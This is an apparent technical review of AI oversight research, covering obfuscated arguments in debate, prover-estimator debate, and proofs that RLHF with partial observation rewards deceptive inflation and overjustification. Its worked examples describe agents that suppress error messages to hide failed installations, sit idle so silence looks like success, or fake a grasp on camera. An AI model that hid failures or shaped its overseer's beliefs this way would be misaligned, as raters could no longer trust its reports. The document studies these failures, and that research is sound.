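An overseer could ask the agent to argue for its answer and have a second AI system look for mistakes, instead of reading the agent's internal computation. In *debate*, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims, its opponent disputes one of them, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim in dispute. The person checks only one path through what may be an enormous argument, which works if the opponent can find the flawed path.

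Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that debaters often cannot locate the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer. They had people play the debaters and the judge on physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. For every question they studied, they could construct an argument for the wrong answer that both debaters knew was flawed, though neither knew where the flaw was. They called such arguments *obfuscated*.

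For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is not prime, but finding its factors is thought to be infeasible. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The opponent therefore has to guess, and the dishonest debater splits the chosen claim in two again. If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that the opponent is still challenging a false claim after 20 splits is about one in a million.

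Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. Their physics arguments are harder to dismiss. In these, the debater chooses a plausible supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

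The judge cannot reject all long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments can also take this form. A dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. In the honest arguments the researchers mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of individual steps. Even that may not be enough. If 100 steps must all hold and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument holds only 37% of the time.

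An expert may know an answer through concepts and instincts built up over thousands of cases, while the only argument a layperson could follow is long and structured quite differently. The expert's knowledge is then little help in finding a mistake in the longer argument, which limits how much explanations can tell an overseer. The experiments provide worked examples but no estimate of how common such arguments are. Beth Barnes has since said that her recipe may not work for every claim.

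### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims. An *estimator* gives the probability that each is true and how those probabilities relate to one another. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains an amount equal to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses that amount if it is wrong.

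Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the estimator nor the prover knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but also states that exactly one is false, so it can consistently reject the main claim. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its expected gain is zero. Saying that 90% is too high does no better, so the prover cannot expect to gain from a flaw that it cannot locate either.

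The full protocol repeats this over several rounds. In each round before the last, the prover earns rewards for predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its earlier ones. In the last round, a human judgment settles the remaining claim. The stakes are multiplied by ρ each round, so an honest prover that eventually shows the estimator to be wrong wins back more than it has lost.

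The main theorem shows that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, where d measures the depth of the debate, no matter how powerful the estimator is. It also shows that for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small error. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover can get about 1/256, while one that is right half the time gets at most 1/512 plus η against such an estimator. The prover's best policy is therefore to answer correctly, as long as η is small compared with these payoffs.

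*Stability* means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. (A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition.) Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because each step can have only a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion will still always fail if exactly one step is wrong each time. With ρ this high, the reward for honesty is about as small as if the critic picked subclaims at random. The protocol therefore suits claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than proofs or other long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked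 proofs for mathematical steps and debate only the rest.

An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose even when it is right. This makes the protocol less useful but does not help dishonest provers, because the limit on their payoff does not depend on stability. Barnes raised this point in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She had always understood the problem as how to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, since an overseer can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the protocol does not solve the examples that first showed the problem.

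The theorem's bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's procedure for building the estimator also needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on an open question, and training would have to find a good estimator some other way. Even with a good estimator, the payoffs favor correct answers only on average, and the judge may be unable to tell who is right on a particular question.

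The most important condition for informed oversight is that the estimator must already have access to what the prover knows. Suppose the prover has copied an essay and claims that none of the library's ten shelves holds its source. An estimator that knows only that the essay is a copy gives each shelf a 90% chance of not holding the source. The prover knows that the source is on shelf seven, so it picks shelf three, says that 90% is too low, and gains 0.1 every time. The theorem rules this out by letting the estimator use the same functions as the prover. In the discussion of the summary, Irving said that the two should be similar models and that the estimator should see the prover's thoughts or context, because a stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot answer. Barnes added that a model may also know things for which no human-understandable argument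 exists, and debate would not bring those out even between identical models.

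## A proof that partial observation rewards misleading or wasteful behavior

Prover-estimator debate needs an overseer that can draw on whatever the agent knows, which the rater in ordinary RLHF can't do. Lang and colleagues worked out what training rewards as a result. In their otherwise standard model, the rater sees only part of each run and has to guess the rest. Training then selects the policy that looks best to the rater. They prove that if this policy isn't truly the best one, the rater overestimates its performance more than the best policy's, underestimates it less, or both.

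### What training learns from a partial view

In the model, an observation function O turns each trajectory s into what the rater sees, O(s). Two trajectories can produce the same observation, as the real grasp and the hover did. The rater knows that some of the run is hidden and forms a belief B, where B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater gives to trajectory s′ after seeing observation o. These probabilities must add up to one but are otherwise unrestricted, so the theorem covers gullible and overly suspicious raters as well as careful ones.

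The rater values an observation at the average return of the trajectories that might lie behind it, weighted by this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

When comparing two runs, the rater follows the Boltzmann choice rule with G_obs in place of G. A training system designed as if the rater saw everything inverts this rule and recovers G_obs, up to an added constant, instead of G. It then trains the policy to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's runs, whereas the rater would want it to maximize J, the average of G.

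### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is the driver installation with discarded error messages, and a similar example with simpler numbers shows how it works. Suppose an agent can skip an optional software package, install it with normal logging, or install it while suppressing error messages. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and skipping 0. Half of all installations succeed. Suppressing error messages lowers the return by 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, perhaps because the user also loses warnings that would have been useful later.

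A success always prints a message. When the rater sees that message, they assume the agent logged normally and value the run at 6. An empty log could mean the agent skipped the package or that it failed and hid the failure. The rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure, which is worth −5, and so values an empty log at −5p.

| What the agent does | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
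| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 3 − 2.5p |
| Skips the package | 0 | −5p |

Normal logging is the best policy, but hiding errors looks better to the rater whenever 3 − 2.5p is greater than 1, or p is below 0.8. Even a rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 50% chance of a concealed failure gives hiding an average of 1.75, which trains the agent to hide errors.

The chance of success doesn't affect this threshold, because success earns the same credit either way. A logged failure lowers the agent's reward by 4, and a hidden one lowers it by 5p. In the paper's version, the penalty is 5 for a failed installation and a further r for hiding it, so the agent does better by hiding the failure when p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure of concealment to deter it, and if r is 5, more than 50% sure. A strong dislike of concealment therefore helps, but only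 in proportion to how much the rater suspects it.

### Two kinds of error and two kinds of failure

To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues split the rater's error on each trajectory into an overestimate and an underestimate:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

When p is 0.5, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2.5, an overestimate of 2.5. A success with errors suppressed is worth 5 but looks like 6, an overestimate of 1. The hiding policy's overestimation error averages 1.75 over its runs, and its underestimation error is zero. With normal logging, both errors are zero.

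A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher. It shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation error and its J are lower. The theorem uses a policy with the highest possible J as the reference.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with Filan, the paper's co-author Scott Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with an example from his childhood. His parents had told him to clean the house, but he wanted to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch would have been deceptive inflation. It would have been overjustification to carry the broom through the living room on every trip so his parents could see him working. The detour would have slowed the cleaning and interrupted their television, but it would have raised their estimate of how much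 he was doing.

### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a policy that maximizes J, and let π_obs be the policy that RLHF selects. Assume a given trajectory always produces the same observation. If π_obs does not maximize J, and π* does not maximize J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. On any one trajectory, the rater cannot both overestimate and underestimate the return, so at least one of the two errors is zero and

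E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging over the runs of a policy π gives

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs(π) − J(π)

π_obs has a higher J_obs than π*, because training selected it for high J_obs. It has a lower J, because π* maximizes J and π_obs does not. The right side of the equation is therefore larger for π_obs, so the left side must be too. That requires π_obs to have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than π*. The first case, combined with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation, and the second, combined with the lower J, is overjustification.

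The condition that π* does not maximize J_obs excludes ties, such as when the robot hand's hover and a real grasp have the same J_obs. A policy that hovers would raise the rater's overestimation without raising J_obs, so it would not meet the strict definition of deceptive inflation. This is a technicality, since the hovering hand still fails to grasp the object.

Most of the proof is routine. Its substantive claim is that RLHF maximizes J_obs, and the rest would apply equally to any other process that picks what looks best. Emmons made this point to Filan, though he wanted to check the mathematics first. The argument above supports him, because it uses only the facts that J_obs went up and J went down. For example, it would apply to a manager who tries several finished agents and keeps the one with the most impressive logs.

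The same equation limits how much true value training can lose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state as a proposition that the rise in the overseer's evaluation error, J_obs − J, must be at least as large as the fall in true return. In the installation example with p at 0.5, the error rises by 1.75 and the true return falls by 1. So if J_obs is never more than 0.5 away from J for any policy, the best-looking policy is at most 1 worse than the best. This requirement is demanding because it covers every policy that training could find. An overseer who is accurate about typical runs may still be far off about the unusual ones that training selects for.

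### When suspicion makes things worse

A sufficiently suspicious rater could prevent the failure in the installation example, but Lang and colleagues show that suspicion does not always work. Suppose that only 30% of installations succeed. Installing with normal logging is now worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, so the agent should skip the package.

Skipping always leaves an empty log, which the rater values at −5p. An agent that installs and hides errors leaves the same empty log 70% of the time and a success message the other 30%, so the rater prefers this to skipping, however suspicious the rater is. Once p is above 0.8, the rater prefers installing with normal logging to both. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. Compared with skipping, the rater's underestimation of the return falls from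 5p to zero, but the true return falls from 0 to −1.

No value of p leads to the right policy here, because a trusting rater trains the agent to conceal failures and a distrustful one trains it to take a bad gamble in full view. In the paper's version, this happens whenever the chance of success is strictly between zero and one third.

### Paying to be seen

In the paper's second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so if the log shows nothing for NumPy, the agent may have installed it successfully or never tried. A verbose option prints proof of success, but also a long output that the user would rather not see.

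Suppose a silent success is worth 5, a verbose success 3 and skipping 0, and that the installation always works. If the rater believes with probability t that a silent log means success, they value it at 5t, so they prefer verbose logging when t is below 0.6. At t = 0.4, the rater values the silent installation at 2 and the verbose one at 3. Training therefore favors the verbose one, and the user loses 2 on every run for confirmation of a success that would have happened anyway.

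If t is above 0.6, verbose logging scores lower than silent installation, but doing nothing produces the same silence and therefore the same score as silent installation. Any risk of a visible error makes doing nothing score higher. Suppose that 10% of installations fail with an error message and a return of −2. The rater then gives silent installation an average score of 4.5t − 0.2, which is always less than the 5t it gives an idle agent. Silent installation has the highest true average return of the three, at 4.3, but training never selects it. The agent logs verbosely when t is below 0.5 and does nothing when t is above 0.5.

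The idle agent is a clear case of deceptive inflation, since a run worth nothing looks worth 4 to a rater with t at 0.8. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because an agent that achieves nothing leaves no silent successes for the rater to underestimate. The name fits poorly, since the agent hasn't justified anything, but the paper's table of results marks the corresponding case as both.

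In another of the paper's examples, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so training picks a mediocre action that nobody could mistake for the disaster. Similarly, an agent might leave a corrupted backup in place because the log of deleting it would look just like the log of deleting a good one. The rater underestimates even the mediocre action slightly, but much less than the best one, so choosing it counts as overjustification. This example also stretches the name, but in a different way. The definition covers any loss of true value that comes with less underestimation, including the loss from avoiding good work that looks bad.

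### Is it bad for an agent to keep its overseer informed?

Filan was not sure that overjustification should worry anyone. People who fear that an AI system is doing its work badly, or who are designing the next system, may be glad that it makes an effort to show what it did. He suggested seeing the extra effort as a burden that people accept because they have reason to worry about deception. Emmons largely agreed, and described it as a burden that comes with caution, not as a new danger. He also found it hopeful that the same training that rewards an agent for inflating the rater's opinion rewards it for correcting an opinion that is too low.

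Information can have value under the theorem, because G is supposed to include everything the rater cares about. If a user wants proof that the library works, a verbose installation is worth more than 3 to that user, and choosing it may not be a mistake. Only providing more information than is worthwhile counts as overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student's weekly hour with an advisor. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If the student spends the full hour on past work, the advisor is better informed but the student gets no guidance.

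Filan noticed a resemblance to costly signaling in economics, where someone gives up something valuable to demonstrate a quality that others cannot see. Emmons pointed out that a trained agent instead gets a higher score for logging verbosely, and the burden falls on the user. Unlike an ordinary signaler, the agent therefore has no reason to limit how much proof it provides.

### Simulations and other training methods

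Lang and colleagues checked their predicted thresholds with a simulated rater. They calculated the exact probability that the rater would choose each trajectory in 28 pairs, trained a reward model on these probabilities and computed the policy with the highest learned reward. They fixed the chance of a successful installation at one half and varied both the rater's belief and the penalty for hiding errors or logging verbosely. In the example with hidden errors, the learned policy switched to normal logging exactly where predicted. In the example with verbose logs, the results matched the predictions except in four settings, where the learned policy logged verbosely instead of skipping the installation.

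The simulated rater was built to follow the model, so these results confirm the algebra and show that a standard learning procedure can find these policies, but they do not provide evidence about real raters.

Some developers train without a separate reward model by using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly to make the responses that raters preferred more likely. Lang and colleagues argue that their theorem also applies to DPO. An earlier result shows that a more general method, of which DPO is a special case, converges to a policy that maximizes an implicit reward fitted to the raters' choices. If the raters saw only partial observations when they chose, the implicit return is G_obs. This argument is short and theoretical, without simulations of its own, but the reasoning is the same as for RLHF.

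### Hiding bad luck

An agent can also learn to conceal things that it did not cause. The paper shows this with an abstract example, retold here with a website. On some days, the site has already lost data before the agent acts, which counts as −10. On other days, the day starts with an hour of routine maintenance, which counts as +2. The site is offline in both cases, and the rater sees only whether it is online. After a data loss, the agent can bring the site back at once or do the maintenance too, which takes a second hour.

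The maintenance is worth doing, since it raises the day's total from −10 to −8. But two hours offline can only mean that data was lost, so the rater correctly values such a day at −8. One hour offline can happen with or without data loss, and if the rater considers the two equally likely, the rater values the day at the average of −10 and 2, or −4. Training therefore teaches the agent to skip the maintenance, because doing so makes the day look better by 4 even though it makes the day worse by 2.

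Reversing the signs gives the opposite waste. Suppose the day starts with a windfall worth 10 and the maintenance costs 2. If the agent brings the site back at once, the day is worth 10 but looks to the rater as if it were worth 4. If the agent does the pointless maintenance, the day is worth 8 and the rater values it correctly. Training favors the maintenance because it reveals the windfall. The rater's feedback is supposed to teach the agent how to act from each starting point, but here it also rewards the agent for influencing what the rater learns about that starting point.

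### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof that RLHF maximizes J_obs requires deterministic observations. If a camera flickers at random, the same run can look different each time, and the rater's choice frequencies average over the possibilities. Suppose one run looks better than another by 4 half the time and equally good the other half, so the average difference is 2. With β at 1, the rater picks the first run 98% of the time when it looks better and 50% when the two look equal, or 74% overall. Fitting returns to that frequency gives a difference of about 1 instead of 2. The learned return is then no longer G_obs, and a policy that maximizes it need not maximize J_obs. The proof's accounting still applies to any policy that has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy.

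The proof also treats each trajectory's return as a separate quantity to learn, whereas the reward model in the 2017 experiments scored single moments and added them up. Emmons noted that such a learner might work out which part of a run the rater liked, and then produce that part without performing for the rater. For example, a system that saw many comparisons might learn that the parents valued clean floors and disliked the trips past the television. However, scoring moments is not a reliable fix, because the reward model in the simulations also scored individual states and its policies still failed almost exactly as predicted.

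The assumptions of unlimited data and perfect optimization are less troubling, because the theorem describes what training rewards and where it would end up if nothing stopped it. A real agent might never try suppressing error messages, and then no rater could reinforce that behavior. The theorem does not give the probability that an agent would learn it or estimate how many training runs that would take.

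Lang and colleagues also show that the Boltzmann choice rule is not the cause, using an example in which no pattern of choices would help. Suppose a thorough repair and a superficial one leave the same clean log, except that the thorough repair, though still better, occasionally triggers a visible error. The rater's choices cannot distinguish the two repairs when both logs are clean. If the system learns that a clean log is better than an error, it selects the superficial repair, which never triggers an error. If it learns the reverse, it selects whatever produces errors most reliably. If it learns that the two are equal, it has no reason to prefer the thorough repair. To do better, it would need another source of information, such as a description of what the rater believes.

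### A rater who knows the policy

The most important assumption is that the rater does not know which policy produced the run. If the rater knows the policy, understands the environment and updates beliefs correctly, J_obs equals J for every policy and the problem disappears. In the installation example, a rater who knew that the agent always suppresses errors would read every empty log as a hidden failure and would credit a success message with 5 instead of 6. Hiding would then appear to be worth 0 on average, its true value.

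The result holds because correct beliefs, averaged over everything the rater might see, match the actual frequencies of the trajectories, although the rater may still be wrong about a particular run. Such a rater would not need to observe anything, since knowing the policy is enough to calculate its average return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the rater's feedback would be redundant as a check on the agent's behavior.

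Even a rater who reasons well needs to know the agent's policy to reward it correctly. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. A rater could have perfectly calibrated expectations about what robots usually do in that room and still be unable to reward this robot for doing its work well. The robot might then learn to carry a clean porcelain plate out of the room as evidence of its work, at the risk of dropping it.

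Accurate beliefs are also hard to maintain during training, because the rater's beliefs shape the policy and the policy determines which beliefs are accurate. A rater who starts with p at 0.5 trains an agent that always hides its failures, so p should have been 1. A rater who starts with p at 0.9 trains an agent that logs normally, and empty logs stop appearing. The second rater's suspicion deters hiding even though there is no longer anything to suspect. Emmons said that he and his coauthors had thought of this as a game in which the rater chooses how to form beliefs according to the policy that will result. This can help when installations succeed half the time, but when they succeed 30% of the time, no level of suspicion gives the right result.

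A complete view during training would not guarantee honesty afterwards either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training based only on an agent's behavior may produce an agent that simulates its evaluator, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

### Is "deceptive" the right word?

Lang and colleagues base their notion of deception on Park and colleagues, who describe it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the other goal. Neither measure refers to anything inside the agent. Emmons said this was deliberate and described it as deception by trial and error. The robot hand could have learned to hover in this way.

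Some stricter definitions of deception require intent. *Honesty is the best policy* (2023) draws on the philosophical literature to define deception formally in *structural causal games*, which model how several agents' decisions affect one another. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work includes intent, which their own definition omits.

Leaving it out means the definition can call a policy deceptive even when the fault lies with the person's reasoning. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person, who then concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The definition would call the robot's policy deceptive if this raised both the robot's score and the person's overestimation. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training produced the policy. An agent might open the door once by chance, but "deceptive" seems more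 natural if it opens the door all the time because that earns approval.

The choice of reference policy also affects whether an agent counts as deceptive. Emmons and his coauthors did not want to call an agent deceptive for failing to read out the phone book, although its user would know more if it did. They avoided this by comparing the agent with the truly best policy, which wouldn't read out the phone book either. But as Filan observed, the best policy might happen to tell the user many things that are hard to convey. A trained agent that said less could then count as deceptive for falling short of an ideal that nobody knows how to build. Emmons and his coauthors had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but he said that this changed the meaning of the definition so much that they thought it too easy to misuse. It would also break the theorem, which requires a reference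 policy that is truly better than the trained one.

Overestimation alone does not show that a policy is bad. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action looks the same as a more valuable but risky one, so the rater overestimates the safe action. The safe action is still the best choice, and training selects it. This is why deceptive inflation is defined by comparing two policies, not by overestimation alone.

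"Deceptive" is a defensible description of the effect on the rater, who ends up with a falsely favorable belief because training rewarded the agent for producing it. But the term doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do next. If an agent has only learned to append a command that discards errors, a rater who starts seeing those errors will train the habit away. An agent that tracks its rater's beliefs and acts to change them may look for another place to hide the errors. Both agents can have the same J, J_obs and estimation errors, so the definition cannot distinguish between them.

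## Correcting for what the rater could not see

Standard RLHF goes wrong under partial observation partly because it treats the rater's feedback as a judgment of what the agent did, when the rater was judging what they believed it did. If a rater approves of the hovering robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, their approval is good evidence that they value holding the ball. A learning system that accounted for this belief could reward real grasps and not the hover. Lang and colleagues work out how much of the rater's preferences such a system could recover if it had an exact model of what the rater sees and believes. In some environments it could recover everything needed to identify the best behavior, but in others even unlimited feedback would not be enough.

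### What feedback leaves undetermined

Suppose a run can end in a real grasp worth 5, a hover worth 0 or a visible miss worth 0. The grasp and the hover look the same on video, and the rater thinks an apparent grasp is real with probability 0.8. The *belief matrix* B has a row for each thing the rater might see and a column for each thing that might have happened:

| What the rater sees | Grasp | Hover | Miss |
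|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent grasp | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Visible miss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the returns gives the rater's value for each video, which is 4 for the apparent grasp and 0 for the miss. Comparisons reveal the difference between these two numbers. If the system sets the value of a miss at 0, it learns that

0.8 × (value of a grasp) + 0.2 × (value of a hover) = 4

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values of 5 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 4 and 4, or 3 and 8. A system that inferred 3 and 8 would train the agent to hover on purpose. Standard RLHF would assign both outcomes a value of 4, so knowing the rater's beliefs can make the result worse. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

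The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that B maps to zero. Here, lowering the return of a grasp by 1 and raising the return of a hover by 4 leaves the rater's value for the video unchanged, and so does any multiple of this change. If ten trajectories produced the same video, there would be nine independent changes of this kind.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its moments, which may also rule out some of these changes. A second matrix, Γ, computes this sum, and its *image*, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that it can produce. Suppose each run has two moments, and in one further run the hand hovers and then moves aside, so the rater can see that it was empty all along. Comparing this run with a miss shows that a moment of hovering is worth no more than a moment of holding nothing. Hovering for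 the whole run must then be worth 0, and the equation gives 5 for a grasp. Raising the value of a full hover by 4 would raise the value of this extra run by 2, which would change the rater's choices.

The theorem says that a return function G̃ fits all of the rater's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function, c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the return up to a constant, just as it does when the rater sees everything. Otherwise, a learning system needs some other reason to choose among the return functions that fit.

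### A test with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested this correction on their two software installation examples. They gave the learning system the simulated rater's exact belief matrix and choice probabilities, and compared the results with standard RLHF in four settings. In the table, suspicion is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log is empty, and trust is the probability the rater assigns to a quiet success.

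| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden; 50% succeed; suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Yes |
| Errors can be hidden; 10% succeed; suspicion 0.9 | Installs with normal logging | Skips the package (best) | Yes |
| Long log optional; 50% succeed; trust 0.9 | Skips the package | Installs quietly (best) | No |
| Long log optional; 50% succeed; trust 0.1 | Installs with the long log | Installs quietly (best) | No |

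Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard RLHF found it in none. The theory explains only two of these successes. In the second setting, the feedback also fits harmful return functions, such as those that put a very high value on a successful installation with errors suppressed, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the luck was in which return function the procedure tended to find, and there is no reason to expect the same luck in another environment.

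The correction can also lead to a better agent that the rater likes less. In the second setting, the best policy is truly worth 1 by the paper's formulas, but the suspicious rater would value it at −4.4. The rater would value the policy from standard RLHF at −2.5, which is correct. A rater who compared the two finished agents would therefore prefer the worse one. Developers who wanted the better agent would have to trust their model of the rater's beliefs over the rater's own opinion.

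### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where the bars measure overall size. The number Q depends on the true belief matrix and on how returns add up in the environment. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's average return, so a policy that is best according to G̃ falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice that amount.

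However, Q can be very large. Suppose the lighting varies, so a grasp and a hover can each produce either a sharp or a blurred clip. The rater assigns the grasp a probability of 0.8 after a sharp clip and 0.2 after a blurred one, and so values the clips at 4 and 1. The system now has two equations and can solve for the values of both outcomes. If it wrongly assumes a probability of 0.3 for blurred clips, it infers 5.2 for the grasp and −0.8 for the hover, close to the true values of 5 and 0.

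Suppose instead that the rater trusts blurred clips almost as much as sharp ones, with a probability of 0.75, and the system assumes 0.85. The error is again 0.1, but the system now infers 3 for a grasp and 8 for a hover. The two clips give it nearly the same information, so a small mistake about either one has a large effect. An error of this size may well exceed the theorem's limit, and the theorem does not establish how large the errors about real raters are.

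### Features instead of whole trajectories

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program contains a security vulnerability. They do so because a rater watching a coding agent does not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states, and nobody could write down a matrix of those probabilities. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature, and each observation has the strengths that the rater believes are present. The return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater's score is the same sum, using the believed strengths.

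Suppose a reviewer scores working code at 2 and similar code at −3 because they notice a vulnerability in it. The vulnerability lowers their score by 5. They also give a third program a 2 because they miss its vulnerability. A system that knows about the vulnerability, and knows that the reviewer missed it, can correct this score to −3. If the reviewer had missed every vulnerability, the system could not tell from their scores whether they dislike vulnerabilities or like them.

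Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed they saw in various observations. In practice, the rater must sometimes think they see each kind of fault that can occur. This condition is much easier to meet than perfect review, but it fails for faults that no rater ever recognizes, which are the ones most likely to survive training.

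Working with features can also greatly reduce the feedback needed. In another example, a child called Alice scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four scores are enough to show that she likes non-linear storytelling and scariness and dislikes the other two. But the calculation assumes that she cares about only these features and that the system knows how strongly she perceives each one.

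Because the true belief model is unknown, Lang and Forré look for a substitute that *covers* it, meaning one that can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model can. If a covering model is complete, any reward that reproduces the rater's scores under that model also gives the correct returns. A model covers the true one if a single linear translation turns its features into the rater's, both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. Nobody needs to know what this translation is, as long as it exists.

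Replacing a model with a looser one that covers it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the original. In one worked example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button, and the rater sees the grid only from below. A model that allows any reward for pressing leaves some ambiguity, because a reward for pressing in one position can cancel a penalty for pressing in its mirror image. Assuming that the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation removes the ambiguity. Such assumptions can replace missing observations if they are true.

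### Building the substitute from a language model

Lang and Forré suggest using a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model such as a language model, to supply the features. One version of the model receives everything the agent did, and its internal activity represents the true features. A second version receives only what the rater saw, and its internal activity should represent what the rater believed. Developers fit linear weights that predict the rater's scores from the second version's activity, then apply the same weights to the first version's activity to score the complete run.

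In the robot example, the second version would receive the misleading video and, ideally, represent the hand as holding the ball, and the reward would become attached to that internal feature. When the first version receives the complete state of the simulation, the feature should be absent if the hand is only hovering, so the hover should receive no reward. When the only problem is that information is missing from the observation, the two versions can be the same model with different inputs. The procedure is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what the rater saw while it learns. In the failures described earlier, it learned from complete trajectories that the rater had judged from a partial view.

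The proposal relies on evidence that foundation models represent many human concepts linearly. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, use a linear map to turn a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. There is much less evidence for a version of the model that shares the rater's blind spots. When the rater sees everything but fails to understand it, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training.

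They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, for good reason. A model can imitate a mistaken person in its answers while its internal activity still represents the truth. If that activity represented a vulnerability that the reviewer had missed, the reviewer's high score would count as approval of the vulnerability under the fitted weights. An earlier version of the model might make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect them to match the reviewer's.

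No test of the proposal appears to have been published as of December 2026. Lang and Forré recommend testing it first with artificial raters whose beliefs are known, in environments small enough that the ambiguity can be calculated, and comparing the results with standard RLHF. They also suggest using sparse autoencoders to check directly whether the rater-like version represents what the rater believes.

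The closest newer work, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), concerns the learning system's beliefs rather than the rater's. The system has to infer the hidden state using an imperfect model of how the environment behaves. The paper bounds the error in the learned reward with separate terms for the limited number of comparisons, the faulty model, and a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term. This is a useful warning for anyone modelling raters, but it doesn't show whether a foundation model can represent a rater's beliefs.

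### Paying for a few full inspections

Developers could avoid modelling beliefs by having raters inspect some runs completely. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few such expensive evaluations with many cheap partial ones. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studied how to divide a fixed budget between good and poor labels. Mallen and Belrose trained language models to answer two-way classification questions, first on cheap labels and then on accurate ones. An accurate label cost $1 in an imaginary currency, and a cheap one, produced by a much smaller model, usually cost $0.10.

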